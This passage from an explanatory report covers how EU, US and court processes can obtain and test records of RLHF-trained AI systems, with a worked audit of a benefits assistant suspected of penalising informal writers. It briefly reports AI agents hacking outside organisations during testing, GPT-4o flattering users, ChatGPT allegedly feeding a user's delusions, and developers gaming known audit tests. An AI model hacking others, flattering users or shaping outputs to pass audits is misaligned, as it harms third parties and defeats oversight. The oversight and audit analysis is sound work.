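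The outside reviewers who studied the attack by OpenAI's agents had to work on terms the company set. But in an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission specifies the access and the deadline, and the developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the work. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. If it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with that or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can raise concerns about an expert's independence.

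But the Commission can use these evaluations only to examine whether a developer complies with the Act or whether its model creates a large-scale risk. It would not evaluate a language model to find out why an agency refused a single claim. The appointed experts must also keep what they learn confidential, so the claimant's expert could not simply ask them for the weights or the results.

### What the Commission has asked so far

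The Commission began using these powers in August 2026, the month they took effect. Mätzler says the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published in December by the privacy association IAPP. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler writes that his firm represents developers of general-purpose models and saw the AI Office's supervision at first hand, so his date may be more reliable.

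Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first was for information on safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48 instead reports that more than 30 companies were asked about safety and security, and that some of the recipients were Chinese. The Commission did not name the recipients. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

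The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false or misleading reply. According to Mondaq, however, requests to developers of general-purpose models are legally binding, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume from the title that it can ignore the questions.

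Two of the companies concerned were apparently OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the AI Office sent them requests after their agents had hacked outside organisations, and that the office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reported in November that the Commission had questioned both companies about safety incidents. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August set, although Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, mentioned much the same topics.

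Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. This is probably in part because they happened during testing, while many of the Act's duties concern models that a company has put on the EU market. The answer also affects what regulators can learn about human feedback. METR's investigators could not find out whether training had encouraged the agents' behaviour. Article 91 might let the Commission ask about this, but not if models under internal testing fall outside the Act.

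None of the reported topics is specific to human feedback. The questions about training content come closest, but they are mainly meant to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. By early December 2026 there was apparently no public record of an Article 92 evaluation or of a fine on a developer of a general-purpose model. So the Commission has not yet shown how much of the feedback record it thinks its powers cover.

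The EU's AI Office may soon handle more cases. In July, the EU added 38 people to the office and opened a confidential channel for technology workers to report violations, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. An engineer who knew that raters had never seen the claim files could use that channel. When the office finds that a company it supervises has broken the rules on AI systems, it must publish the main content of its decision.

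### Why raters do not count as human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". A supplier cannot meet this requirement by telling the benefits agency that hundreds of people judged its assistant's letters during training, because those people finished their work before the claimant applied.

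The duty of oversight requires that the person overseeing the assistant be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for her own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A caseworker with the claim file can do these things if the agency gives her enough time and authority. Raters give their feedback during training, before the assistant writes a refusal in a particular case, so they cannot reverse it.

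Annex IV also requires providers to describe their labelling procedures with the training data and to assess their oversight measures under a separate entry. A provider that described its raters in detail but left the oversight entry blank would have an incomplete file.

The supplier could argue more strongly that feedback training contributes to the oversight measures that Article 14 allows a provider to build into the system before selling it. Raters might, for example, reward letters that cite the page of the file behind each finding, which would help a caseworker check them. The training would support the caseworker's oversight but not replace it, and the provider would have to show that the letters are easier to check. The experiments by Wen and colleagues are a reason not to assume this, because people became worse at judging a model's outputs after it was trained to please them.

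Oversight under Article 14 doesn't guarantee inspectability either. Annex IV requires technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs, but not an account of how the model computed them. Like the people who check MIDAS's fraud findings in Michigan, a caseworker could correct the assistant's errors without learning why it made them, and still meet the oversight duty.

### Powers and promises in the United States

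The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's documentation duties, but a regulator can use older powers. In July 2023, the Washington Post published a civil investigative demand that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had sent to OpenAI. Such a demand compels a company to produce documents or written answers. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, or had harmed consumers, for example by generating false statements about them. It also asked about OpenAI's use of human feedback in developing its models.

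The FTC could therefore demand information about preference labels without a law that mentions them, as long as it was investigating a possible breach of consumer law and the information was relevant to that investigation. A company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw a demand. The information the company hands over normally stays confidential, so the FTC may learn a good deal about raters without the public learning anything.

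In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The inquiry's existence does not establish that the FTC has asked for any feedback records, but the 2023 demand shows that it knows how to request them.

Lawmakers in California have considered giving private auditors a larger role. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies audit and certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. Each body would have proposed its own way of auditing, and its access to labels or a reward model would have depended on that proposal. Developers might have preferred a body that asked for less. AB 1405, from the same year, would have made auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and let people report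 auditors' misconduct. Such a register could help an agency avoid a bad auditor, but enrolment alone would not entitle an auditor to see a developer's records.

The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the White House accord of September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. If a company refuses to give an auditor the rater instructions, the auditor can complain to the board or resign, but cannot compel the company to produce them. A benefits agency could secure stronger rights by contract if it made access to the labels, the reward model and the saved copies a condition of buying the assistant.

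## What courts have required and obtained

The refused claimant is not a party to the agency's contract with its supplier, so she may have to go to court. The court might have to decide what the agency must tell her about the decision, which records the agency and the developer must hand over, and whether an expert's evidence about the assistant is reliable enough to use. Different rules apply to each question, so she could win a clear explanation without seeing any records, or get 20,000 preference labels and find no expert who can connect them to her refusal.

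### What the agency must explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. The main ruling on what this phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm argued in court that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court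 ruled in her favour in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already disclosed enough. She challenged that decision, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her.

The Vienna court's expert had proposed a demanding list of disclosures, including the customer's data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each item, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after the customer's own, so that the customer could check the firm's account.

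The Court of Justice did not adopt this list as the standard. It held that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She needs the explanation to contest the decision, and the complexity of the firm's system does not excuse it from giving one. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

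A benefits agency could produce that kind of explanation for a language model with only black-box access. Suppose the refusal letter says the claimant's income of €1,450 exceeds the €1,400 limit. The agency reruns her file 20 times with an income of €1,350, and the model still refuses the claim 19 times. The agency then restores the original income and adds ten pages with no new facts, and the model grants the claim 17 times. The model evidently did not apply the income limit that the letter cites.

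This test would not show how the assistant's computation uses the length of the file, but the ruling doesn't seem to require that. It also wouldn't help the agency to say that 300 caseworkers had compared draft letters during training, because that describes how the developer made the assistant, and the ruling concerns how a system used one person's data.

The Court also held that a firm that considers the required information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore rules out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. If a court needed rater instructions to explain a decision, the developer could ask the court to keep them confidential but could not withhold them just by calling them secret.

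The agency may reply that a caseworker signed the refusal, so no computer decided alone. In an earlier ruling, SCHUFA (2023), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If caseworkers sign nearly every draft unchanged, the claimant could argue that they draw strongly on the assistant. But the agency could dispute the comparison because SCHUFA concerned a probability score.

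Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

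Article 86's wording could entitle her to less of an explanation than the GDPR ruling would. An agency might claim to satisfy it by saying that the assistant drafted the letter, a caseworker approved it and her income was the main element of the decision. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but she probably cannot rely on it until December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to cover systems like this one.

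### Two American cases about secret scores

In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe, kept the weight of each factor secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and criminal records behind the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including one about the secret weights, and barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

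A federal court in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy in 2017. When deciding which teachers to dismiss, Houston's school district had used EVAAS, a program that rates teachers by their pupils' progress in tests. The software company SAS kept the equations and code secret, so the teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not check them. The court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. It did not think it should force SAS to reveal its secrets, and wrote that the proper remedy for a policy of deciding dismissals this way was to overturn the policy. The district later settled.

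Neither Northpointe nor SAS trained its system by RLHF, and nothing suggests that Dun & Bradstreet did. The cases show what courts expect from someone who relies on an opaque score, but they are not evidence about the effects of human feedback. Northpointe and SAS could have disclosed how they calculated a score, whereas the developer of a large language model can disclose every weight and still be unable to say why the model refused a claim. The Houston court's remedy would still work for such a model, because an agency can stop using decisions that nobody can check.

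### What AI developers have handed over

US courts have ordered AI developers to produce much more material through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand records from the other. The records must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportionate to the case. A protective order usually limits who may see them.

Authors and news organisations are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that the news organisations asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT logs OpenAI had kept. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, but OpenAI then proposed to search the logs for the plaintiffs' works and produce only the matching conversations. A magistrate judge refused, and a district judge upheld her order on 5 January 2026. The other conversations were relevant because they could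 show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals, which bears on OpenAI's fair use defence. To protect users, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order covered what remained.

The claimant could face the same issue if the agency searched its letters for the word "nationality" and produced only the matches. She would miss every refusal where nationality affected the decision but the letter did not mention it, so she would need a random sample of decisions.

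Sample size matters too, as music publishers' suit against Anthropic shows. *Chen Decl. ISO Anthropic’s Sampling Proposal* (Chen, 2025) describes a court order to produce a "statistically significant" sample of prompts and outputs from Claude. The publishers wanted 24.5 million records to catch rare events as well as common ones, according to *Parties in Concord Music v. Anthropic dispute sampling protocol* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases. The *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court’s October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) describes a random sample of 5 million, plus about 15,000 pairs that Anthropic found by searching for keywords near the songs' titles or lyrics.

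The publishers had a reasonable point about rare events. If something happens once in every 10 million records, a random sample of 5 million has a 61 per cent chance of missing it, compared with 9 per cent for a sample of 24.5 million.

Plaintiffs may also have to disclose their own tests. *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that the court ordered the publishers to tell Anthropic how many prompts they had tried on Claude. If the claimant's expert presents 40 suspicious refusals, the agency will want to know whether she found them in 100 attempts or 50,000.

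Courts have also ordered access to training data. In September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Anthropic to produce the raw text, extracted text and metadata from LibGen and PiLiMi, two collections of pirated books. OpenAI let the news organisations' lawyers search its training data on virtual machines that it controlled. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court in that case that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased search results from one of the machines, but OpenAI disputed their account. Inspectors who work on the other side's computers can guard against losing their results by keeping their own copy where the terms allow it.

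Sworn testimony can fill gaps in the documents. Weld (2026), in *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*, reports that OpenAI had to give the copyright plaintiffs three of its executives' testimony from a separate case brought by Elon Musk. An engineer under oath could also explain how a developer weighted its reward model against other signals.

In lawsuits over harm to users, the main records so far are individual conversations. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI had closed an account attributed to the killer for violent content but had not alerted the police. British Columbia and others are suing the company. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), a federal judge in California ruled on 3 December that most of the ChatGPT conversations quoted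 in the lawsuits must become public. She allowed OpenAI to hide only one name and practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons. OpenAI had argued for secrecy by citing a Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy in British Columbia, but no Canadian authority had formally asked the court to keep the documents sealed.

### Whether anyone has obtained the feedback record

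There appears to be no publicly known court case in which a developer has handed over preference labels, rater guidelines or a reward model. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because protective orders keep much of what the parties exchange out of public view and few people have searched court files for such material.

In the publishers' case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) defined "Claude" for discovery in a way that could cover a reward model. The definition includes the released versions, as well as models that Anthropic used to train a released version and that had the publishers' lyrics in their training data. A reward model built on a language model trained on the lyrics would seem to fit. Anthropic could still object to particular requests, and the definition does not show whether the publishers requested or received a reward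 model.

The publishers also have a reason to ask about fine-tuning, because they accuse Anthropic of copying lyrics again at that stage, according to Knowing Machines' case summary, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*. But a copyright plaintiff mainly wants to know whether a work is in the data, not which of two answers a rater preferred. Plaintiffs who claim that a chatbot flattered or encouraged someone have a better argument that they need the labels and the reward model, which could show whether training rewarded such behaviour.

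### What an expert may tell a court

Once the claimant has the records, she will probably need an expert to interpret them. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side offering the expert to show that the expert's testimony more likely than not will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Judges also consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other specialists accept it. Benefits tribunals usually apply looser rules, but they will have similar doubts about an untested method.

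Resubmitting the claim is probably the easiest method to defend. Suppose the expert submits the claimant's file 100 times under each of two nationalities, and the assistant refuses it 80 times under one and 50 times under the other. If nationality had no effect, a gap of more than about 13 points would appear by chance only one time in 20. The opponent could still object that the agency had replaced the assistant since the refusal, so the test, though reliable, did not apply to the disputed decision.

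Evidence from inside the model would be harder to defend in court. An expert who relied on a probe would have to explain why it should work on this assistant, since a probe that detects planted flaws may miss those that arise in ordinary training. If she used a language model to summarise 20,000 labels, she would have to justify the summary too. Experts must already show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable, according to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

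Bellin sees a gap in the rules when AI output is offered without an expert witness. A police officer might testify that ChatGPT identified the culprit, and no federal rule directly prevents this. Proposed Rule 707 would fill the gap by applying the conditions of Rule 702 to AI output that would count as expert evidence if a person gave it. The rule would matter to the claimant if the agency used the assistant's own assessment to prove that her income was too high. But the refusal letter would normally be before the court as the decision she is challenging, and Rule 707 would not make the agency explain it.

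By December 2026, the rule was still a draft. The judiciary had published it for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. On 7 May 2026, the evidence rules committee decided not to advance it. The committee revised the text but wanted specialists to examine it first, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 15 October, the specialists had trouble separating AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

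The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. If nobody can, the accompanying note advises courts to find, in most cases, that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. The party could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system rarely makes errors.

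A developer could use its feedback record for the first part of that showing, but judges would still need the error rate. If the assistant is right about 98 per cent of claims, a court might accept its output as evidence of someone's entitlement, but that figure does not explain why the assistant refused a particular claimant.

### What rater guidelines can prove

Suppose the claimant does obtain the rater guidelines and finds that they told raters to prefer letters that "close the matter". The letter refusing her claim left out the paragraph on how to appeal, and she missed the deadline. Her lawyer argues that the guidelines explain the omission.

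They are good evidence of what the developer wanted from the letters. A developer that rewards letters for closing the matter can hardly claim it could not foresee that they would include less information about appeals. A rater's complaint about this before release would strengthen the case for foreseeability.

To explain the omission, the lawyer must also show that the raters followed the guidelines, that the reward model learned the preference from their choices, and that training changed how often the assistant left the paragraph out. The lawyer must then show that this change affected this letter, because the agency might have told the assistant to keep letters to one page, and the assistant could then have left the paragraph out whatever the raters had preferred.

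Written intentions can even point the wrong way, as they did when GPT-4o flattered users although OpenAI's own specification discouraged it.

The claimant's expert could get closer to the cause with copies of the assistant from before and after feedback training. She runs both on many similar claims and counts the letters without the paragraph. If training never restored the paragraph to a letter that would otherwise have lacked it, the share of omissions due to training is:

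(rate after − rate before) / rate after

| Letters without the paragraph, before training | After training | Share of omissions due to training |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 45% | 67% |
| 30% | 45% | 33% |
| 45% | 45% | 0% |

The guidelines could be identical in all three rows. A civil court normally asks what is more likely than not, so only the first row would support the lawyer's argument without further evidence. In drug and chemical cases, some US courts have similarly asked whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease. The expert should also run both copies on the claimant's own file, because the rates for her claim may differ from the average.

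Even a clear result would show only that training made the omission more likely, not how the assistant came to leave the paragraph out. That is enough for some claims. If the claimant sues for negligence, she might not have to explain the assistant's computation, but she may need to prove that the developer could foresee the omission and failed to take reasonable care, and that she would have appealed in time if the letter had told her how.

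Causation is also at issue in a lawsuit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. Soelberg killed her and then himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. In an April 2026 ruling quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge separated the question of whether the model encouraged delusions "in a manner that caused" the mother's death from whether it did so in a manner that caused Soelberg's.

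OpenAI had acknowledged in May 2025 that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the estate could cite this as evidence that the company could foresee the risk. The estate would need Soelberg's conversations to show what ChatGPT told him, and would then have to prove that those conversations contributed to the deaths. Feedback records could help explain why the model tended to agree with users, but they could not prove either point.

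For a discrimination claim, the reason for the decision can matter much more. Suppose the developer's guidelines told raters to ignore nationality, but in a test the assistant refused the claimant's file 80 times out of 100 with her nationality and 50 times out of 100 with another. The guidelines would be some evidence that the developer took care, but the court should give the test more weight in deciding whether nationality affected the result.

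## What a sound evaluation would require

An expert who resubmits claims to show discrimination needs a well-designed test, and usually other evidence too. Suppose an independent auditor investigates a charity's complaint that the benefits assistant disfavours people who write informally. The charity believes the agency refuses its clients, who send messages such as "lost my job in march, cant pay the rent", more often than people who write in full sentences.

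### What the complaint claims

The charity could mean any of the following:

- The agency refuses informal writers more often than other claimants.
- The assistant would have granted some of their claims if they had stated the same facts formally.
- Training on human feedback taught the assistant to do this.

The agency's records may be enough to show a difference in refusal rates, but the difference could have an innocent cause, such as informal writers sending fewer documents. The auditor needs an experiment to show that style itself leads to refusals. To show that the raters' feedback caused the assistant to respond to style this way, she needs the feedback record and preferably a copy of the model from before feedback training.

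She also has to know who will use her findings. A regulator deciding whether to open an investigation may need only a reasonable suspicion, which is less than a civil court requires. Before testing anything, she writes down how large an effect would matter, say a gap of two percentage points between the refusal rates for formal and informal versions of the same claims. Otherwise she could choose the threshold to suit the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, recommends fixing criteria in advance but leaving auditors free to choose their methods and to widen an inquiry if they find something unexpected.

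### Keeping the version that drafted the refusals

The assistant consists of its weights, standing instructions, a randomness setting, regulations it can look up, and perhaps software that processes a claim before it reaches the model. The auditor needs all of these as they were on the dates of the refusals. She should ask the agency to preserve them immediately, because a routine update could overwrite them during the inspection.

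She then reruns several hundred old claims to check that she has the right version. If the agency's files show that the assistant drafted refusals for 45 per cent of them and her copy does so for only 30 per cent, something is missing or has changed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model to confirm that they are testing the one in use.

The dates of updates can be evidence. If the refusal rate for informal claims rose in the week of an update and the rate for formal claims did not, that supports the complaint. Steady rates across several updates would be weak evidence against the idea that a particular update caused the problem. An agency should keep each version of the system at least until nobody can appeal the refusals that version drafted.

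### What the developer should disclose

The 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues lists 11 things that companies using RLHF for high-stakes applications should disclose to the public or to auditors. The table applies the list to the charity's complaint. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.)

| What the developer should disclose | What it could show here | What a legal inquiry would still need |
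|---|---|---|
| Pretraining process and data | Biases the model may have had before any rater saw its work | Evidence that a bias survived later training |
| How it selected and trained raters | Whether the raters were competent to judge claims, and whom they represented | The raters' actual choices |
| How it chose examples for feedback | Whether raters saw any informal claims | The examples themselves |
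| Type of feedback | Whether raters could give reasons | The reasons, if anyone recorded them |
| Quality checks and consistency between raters | Whether raters shared a standard | Whether the standard was lawful |
| How it fitted the reward model and treated disagreement | Whether it treated a tolerant minority of raters as noise | What the reward model learned |
| Tests of the reward model | Whether anyone checked the effect of style on its scores | The reward model, so that an expert can repeat the tests |
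| Tests of the trained model | Known failures with informal writing | Proof that the tested version drafted these refusals |
| Audits and red teaming | Whether anyone had warned the developer | The auditors' evidence and terms of work |
| Expected risks and failures | Whether the developer foresaw the problem | Proof that it happened to these claimants |
| Plans for monitoring and correcting failures | Whether the developer meant to look for the problem | Records of what it actually did |

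Casper and colleagues chose these items because they could indicate risks, and they work well for that purpose. But almost all of them are the developer's own descriptions or reports. The list omits the labels, the reward model and a record of which training run produced the version the agency used, so the auditor should ask for those as well.

If the developer told raters to treat careless writing as a sign that a claim is unreliable, that would support the complaint. Instructions to ignore style would be evidence that the developer did not want this result, though raters may not have followed them. A test by the developer that found no effect of style would be better evidence against the complaint, if the auditor could repeat the test.

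Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, agree that meaningful insight into a model trained with RLHF requires detailed information on the feedback, the reward model and the trained model. But under their reporting scheme, developers would describe human feedback and reward functions only to governments, while independent experts would receive information about risks and safety measures. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for aligning a model belong in both categories. A developer could therefore argue that its feedback record was commercially sensitive, and the charity's auditor might have to go through a regulator to see it.

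The record also contains information about the raters, whose privacy matters too. The auditor seldom needs their names. If the developer replaces each name with a code that stays the same across labels, she can check whether a handful of people produced a pattern. Age, nationality and location together might identify someone in a small group, so she could use broad categories or view the full details only at the developer's offices. She should ask how long each comparison took, because the 2023 survey warns that people increasingly hand such work to chatbots. A rater who regularly chose between two long letters within four seconds probably did not read them. If she interviews raters, she should not share their individual answers with their employer.

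### Pairs of claims that differ only in style

The central test uses 1,000 real claims with the personal details removed. For each one, the auditor prepares a formal and an informal version with the same facts, the same documents and roughly the same length. People who write informally should help with this, since an expert's imitation of slang may be a caricature. Caseworkers who do not know the purpose of the test then check that both versions justify the same decision. She runs each version once, in random order. Suppose she gets this result:

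| | Assistant grants the informal version | Assistant refuses the informal version |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant grants the formal version | 640 | 66 |
| Assistant refuses the formal version | 24 | 270 |

The assistant refuses 33.6 per cent of the informal versions and 29.4 per cent of the formal ones, a gap of 4.2 points. To see whether this could be chance, the auditor needs only the 90 pairs with different outcomes. If style made no difference, about 45 would go each way. The usual test statistic is:

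z = (66 − 24) / √(66 + 24) ≈ 4.4

A split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is 2.4 to 6.0 points, entirely above the threshold she set. If she had compared 1,000 formal claims with 1,000 informal claims from other people, the same gap would have occurred by chance about one time in 20, and an opponent could have attributed it to differences between the claimants.

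If the 90 pairs split evenly, that would be evidence against the complaint. The interval would run from about −1.9 to +1.9 points, so she could rule out a gap of two points. With 100 pairs and nine differing outcomes, the interval would be about three times as wide, and failing to find a gap would be only weak evidence that none exists.

She also needs control pairs, in which both versions are formal but worded differently, to measure how often the assistant changes its decision for no good reason. If 90 of 1,000 control pairs also had different outcomes, general inconsistency would explain the 90 differences among the informal pairs, but not why 66 of them went against the informal writer. She should report that inconsistency as a separate fault, since a harmless rewording would have reversed nine decisions in 100.

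Further tests could vary spelling, slang and dialect separately. A penalty for dialect might support a stronger discrimination claim than a penalty for missing capitals if the dialect is associated with an ethnic group. The evaluator should also look at the final decisions on file, because caseworkers may have corrected the bias in the drafts or made it worse.

The agency and the developer should not see the test claims beforehand. Casper and colleagues warn in their 2024 audit paper that developers who know an auditor's tests can change the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

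### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

Some faults are too rare to show up in 1,000 pairs. Suppose the charity also has one letter in which the assistant told a claimant that her informal message was not a valid claim and closed the file. The auditor draws 3,000 informal claims at random, runs them through the assistant, and finds no such letter.

This does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in 3,000 tests is (1 − p)^3,000. She looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

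(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

An evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can state with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent, because a higher rate would have given her less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, which gives 1 per cent for 300 tests and 0.01 per cent for 30,000. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would have raised the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

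A rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high. If the agency receives 200,000 informal claims a year, that rate would mean 200 wrongly closed files. The charity's one letter, if genuine, proves that the failure can happen, and the 3,000 tests are evidence only that it doesn't happen often.

The tests must also be independent. If the auditor had reworded each of 100 claims 30 times, she would have run 3,000 tests, but the rewordings of a claim might all succeed or fail together. In the worst case she would have only 100 independent results, and the limit would be about 3 per cent.

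The result applies only to claims like those she tested. Suppose a fifth of informal claims arrive as transcribed voice messages, and she tested none of them. The assistant could fail on every one, so she could state only that the failure rate for informal claims in general is at most about 20 per cent. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators can learn much from their results about settings they did not test.

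### Looking for the preference in the labels and the reward model

The matched pairs show that style affects the drafts, but not whether the raters caused this effect. The methods for summarising labels described earlier could help the auditor find out what the raters rewarded. She must check whose writing they were judging, because a preference for formal letters from the assistant would not be evidence that they penalised informal claimants.

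The relevant labels are those on pairs where one draft grants a claim and the other refuses it. If raters chose the refusal for 45 per cent of the informal claims but only 30 per cent of equally strong formal ones, that would support the complaint. Equal rates would count against it. If the data contain no informal claims, raters cannot have taught this preference directly, although the reward model may have generalized from other examples.

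The auditor can test the reward model with her matched pairs, but she could easily misread its scores. Suppose two reward models give the same scores for the formal version of a claim and differ on the informal one:

| Version of the claim | Score of the draft that grants | Score of the draft that refuses | Lead of the draft that grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, either reward model | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
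| Informal, reward model A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Informal, reward model B | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Reward model A takes the same full point off both drafts replying to the informal version, which looks like prejudice but gives the assistant no extra reason to refuse. Reward model B does give it a reason, because it moves the lead by 0.8 points towards refusal. If the starting model treated the two versions alike, ideal training with the drift penalty τ at 0.5, as before, would make the odds of refusal about five times as high for the informal version as for the formal one (e^1.6 ≈ 5). A pattern like reward model B's, repeated over many pairs, would be good evidence that the reward favoured the bias.

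### Testing whether style drives the refusals

The auditor should rule out simple causes before she examines the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues (2024) point out that someone with only black-box access cannot study a system's input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. Perhaps a small program extracts the claimant's income before the model reads the claim, and it misreads "1.4k a month" as €1.40. The charity would then be right that informal writers suffer, but the fault would lie in the extraction program rather than the raters or the model, and the agency could fix it quickly.

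If the fault is in the model, she would learn little from a probe for informal writing, because a language model has to represent the words it reads. She learns more from activation patching. For the 66 claims that the assistant refused only in the informal version, she replaces the part of its activity that seems to carry style with the corresponding activity from the formal version. If this turns 48 refusals into grants, and replacing an unrelated part of the same size turns only five, style probably drives these decisions. She should also patch activity from the informal version into the formal one, to see whether grants turn into refusals.

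The replacement might carry over more than style, such as a clearer reading of a date, so she needs to repeat the test on pairs where both versions state every fact plainly. If the replacement changes nothing, that is only weak evidence against her explanation, because she may have chosen the wrong part of the model. The finding from the matched pairs would still hold, since the assistant refused informal claims more often whatever the mechanism.

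She can also run the pairs on the copy from before feedback training. A gap of 4.0 points there would mean that most of the gap existed before that training, while a gap of 0.5 would suggest that the training produced most of it. If that stage combined human labels with automatic rewards, she would have to ask the developer to retrain a copy without the labels to isolate their effect.

### Reporting confidence and gaps

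The auditor should give a separate conclusion for each part of the complaint. She might write that the agency's records show more refusals for informal writers, and that style itself very probably adds 2.4 to 6.0 points to the refusal rate for claims like those tested. She might add that she could not establish whether raters caused this, because the developer had deleted the earlier copy. She should name the version she tested and list every access request that the agency or developer declined.

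Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that disputes go to arbitration. Such inferences have to be modest. If a developer withholds its labels, the auditor can decline to accept its assurance that raters ignored style, but has no grounds to report that they penalised it. The proposal would also let a company correct factual errors in a draft without influencing the conclusions. Findings should lapse when something they depend on changes, which for an AI system may happen within days or weeks.

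Readers also need to know how much an auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, summarised below with their very uncertain cost estimates.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
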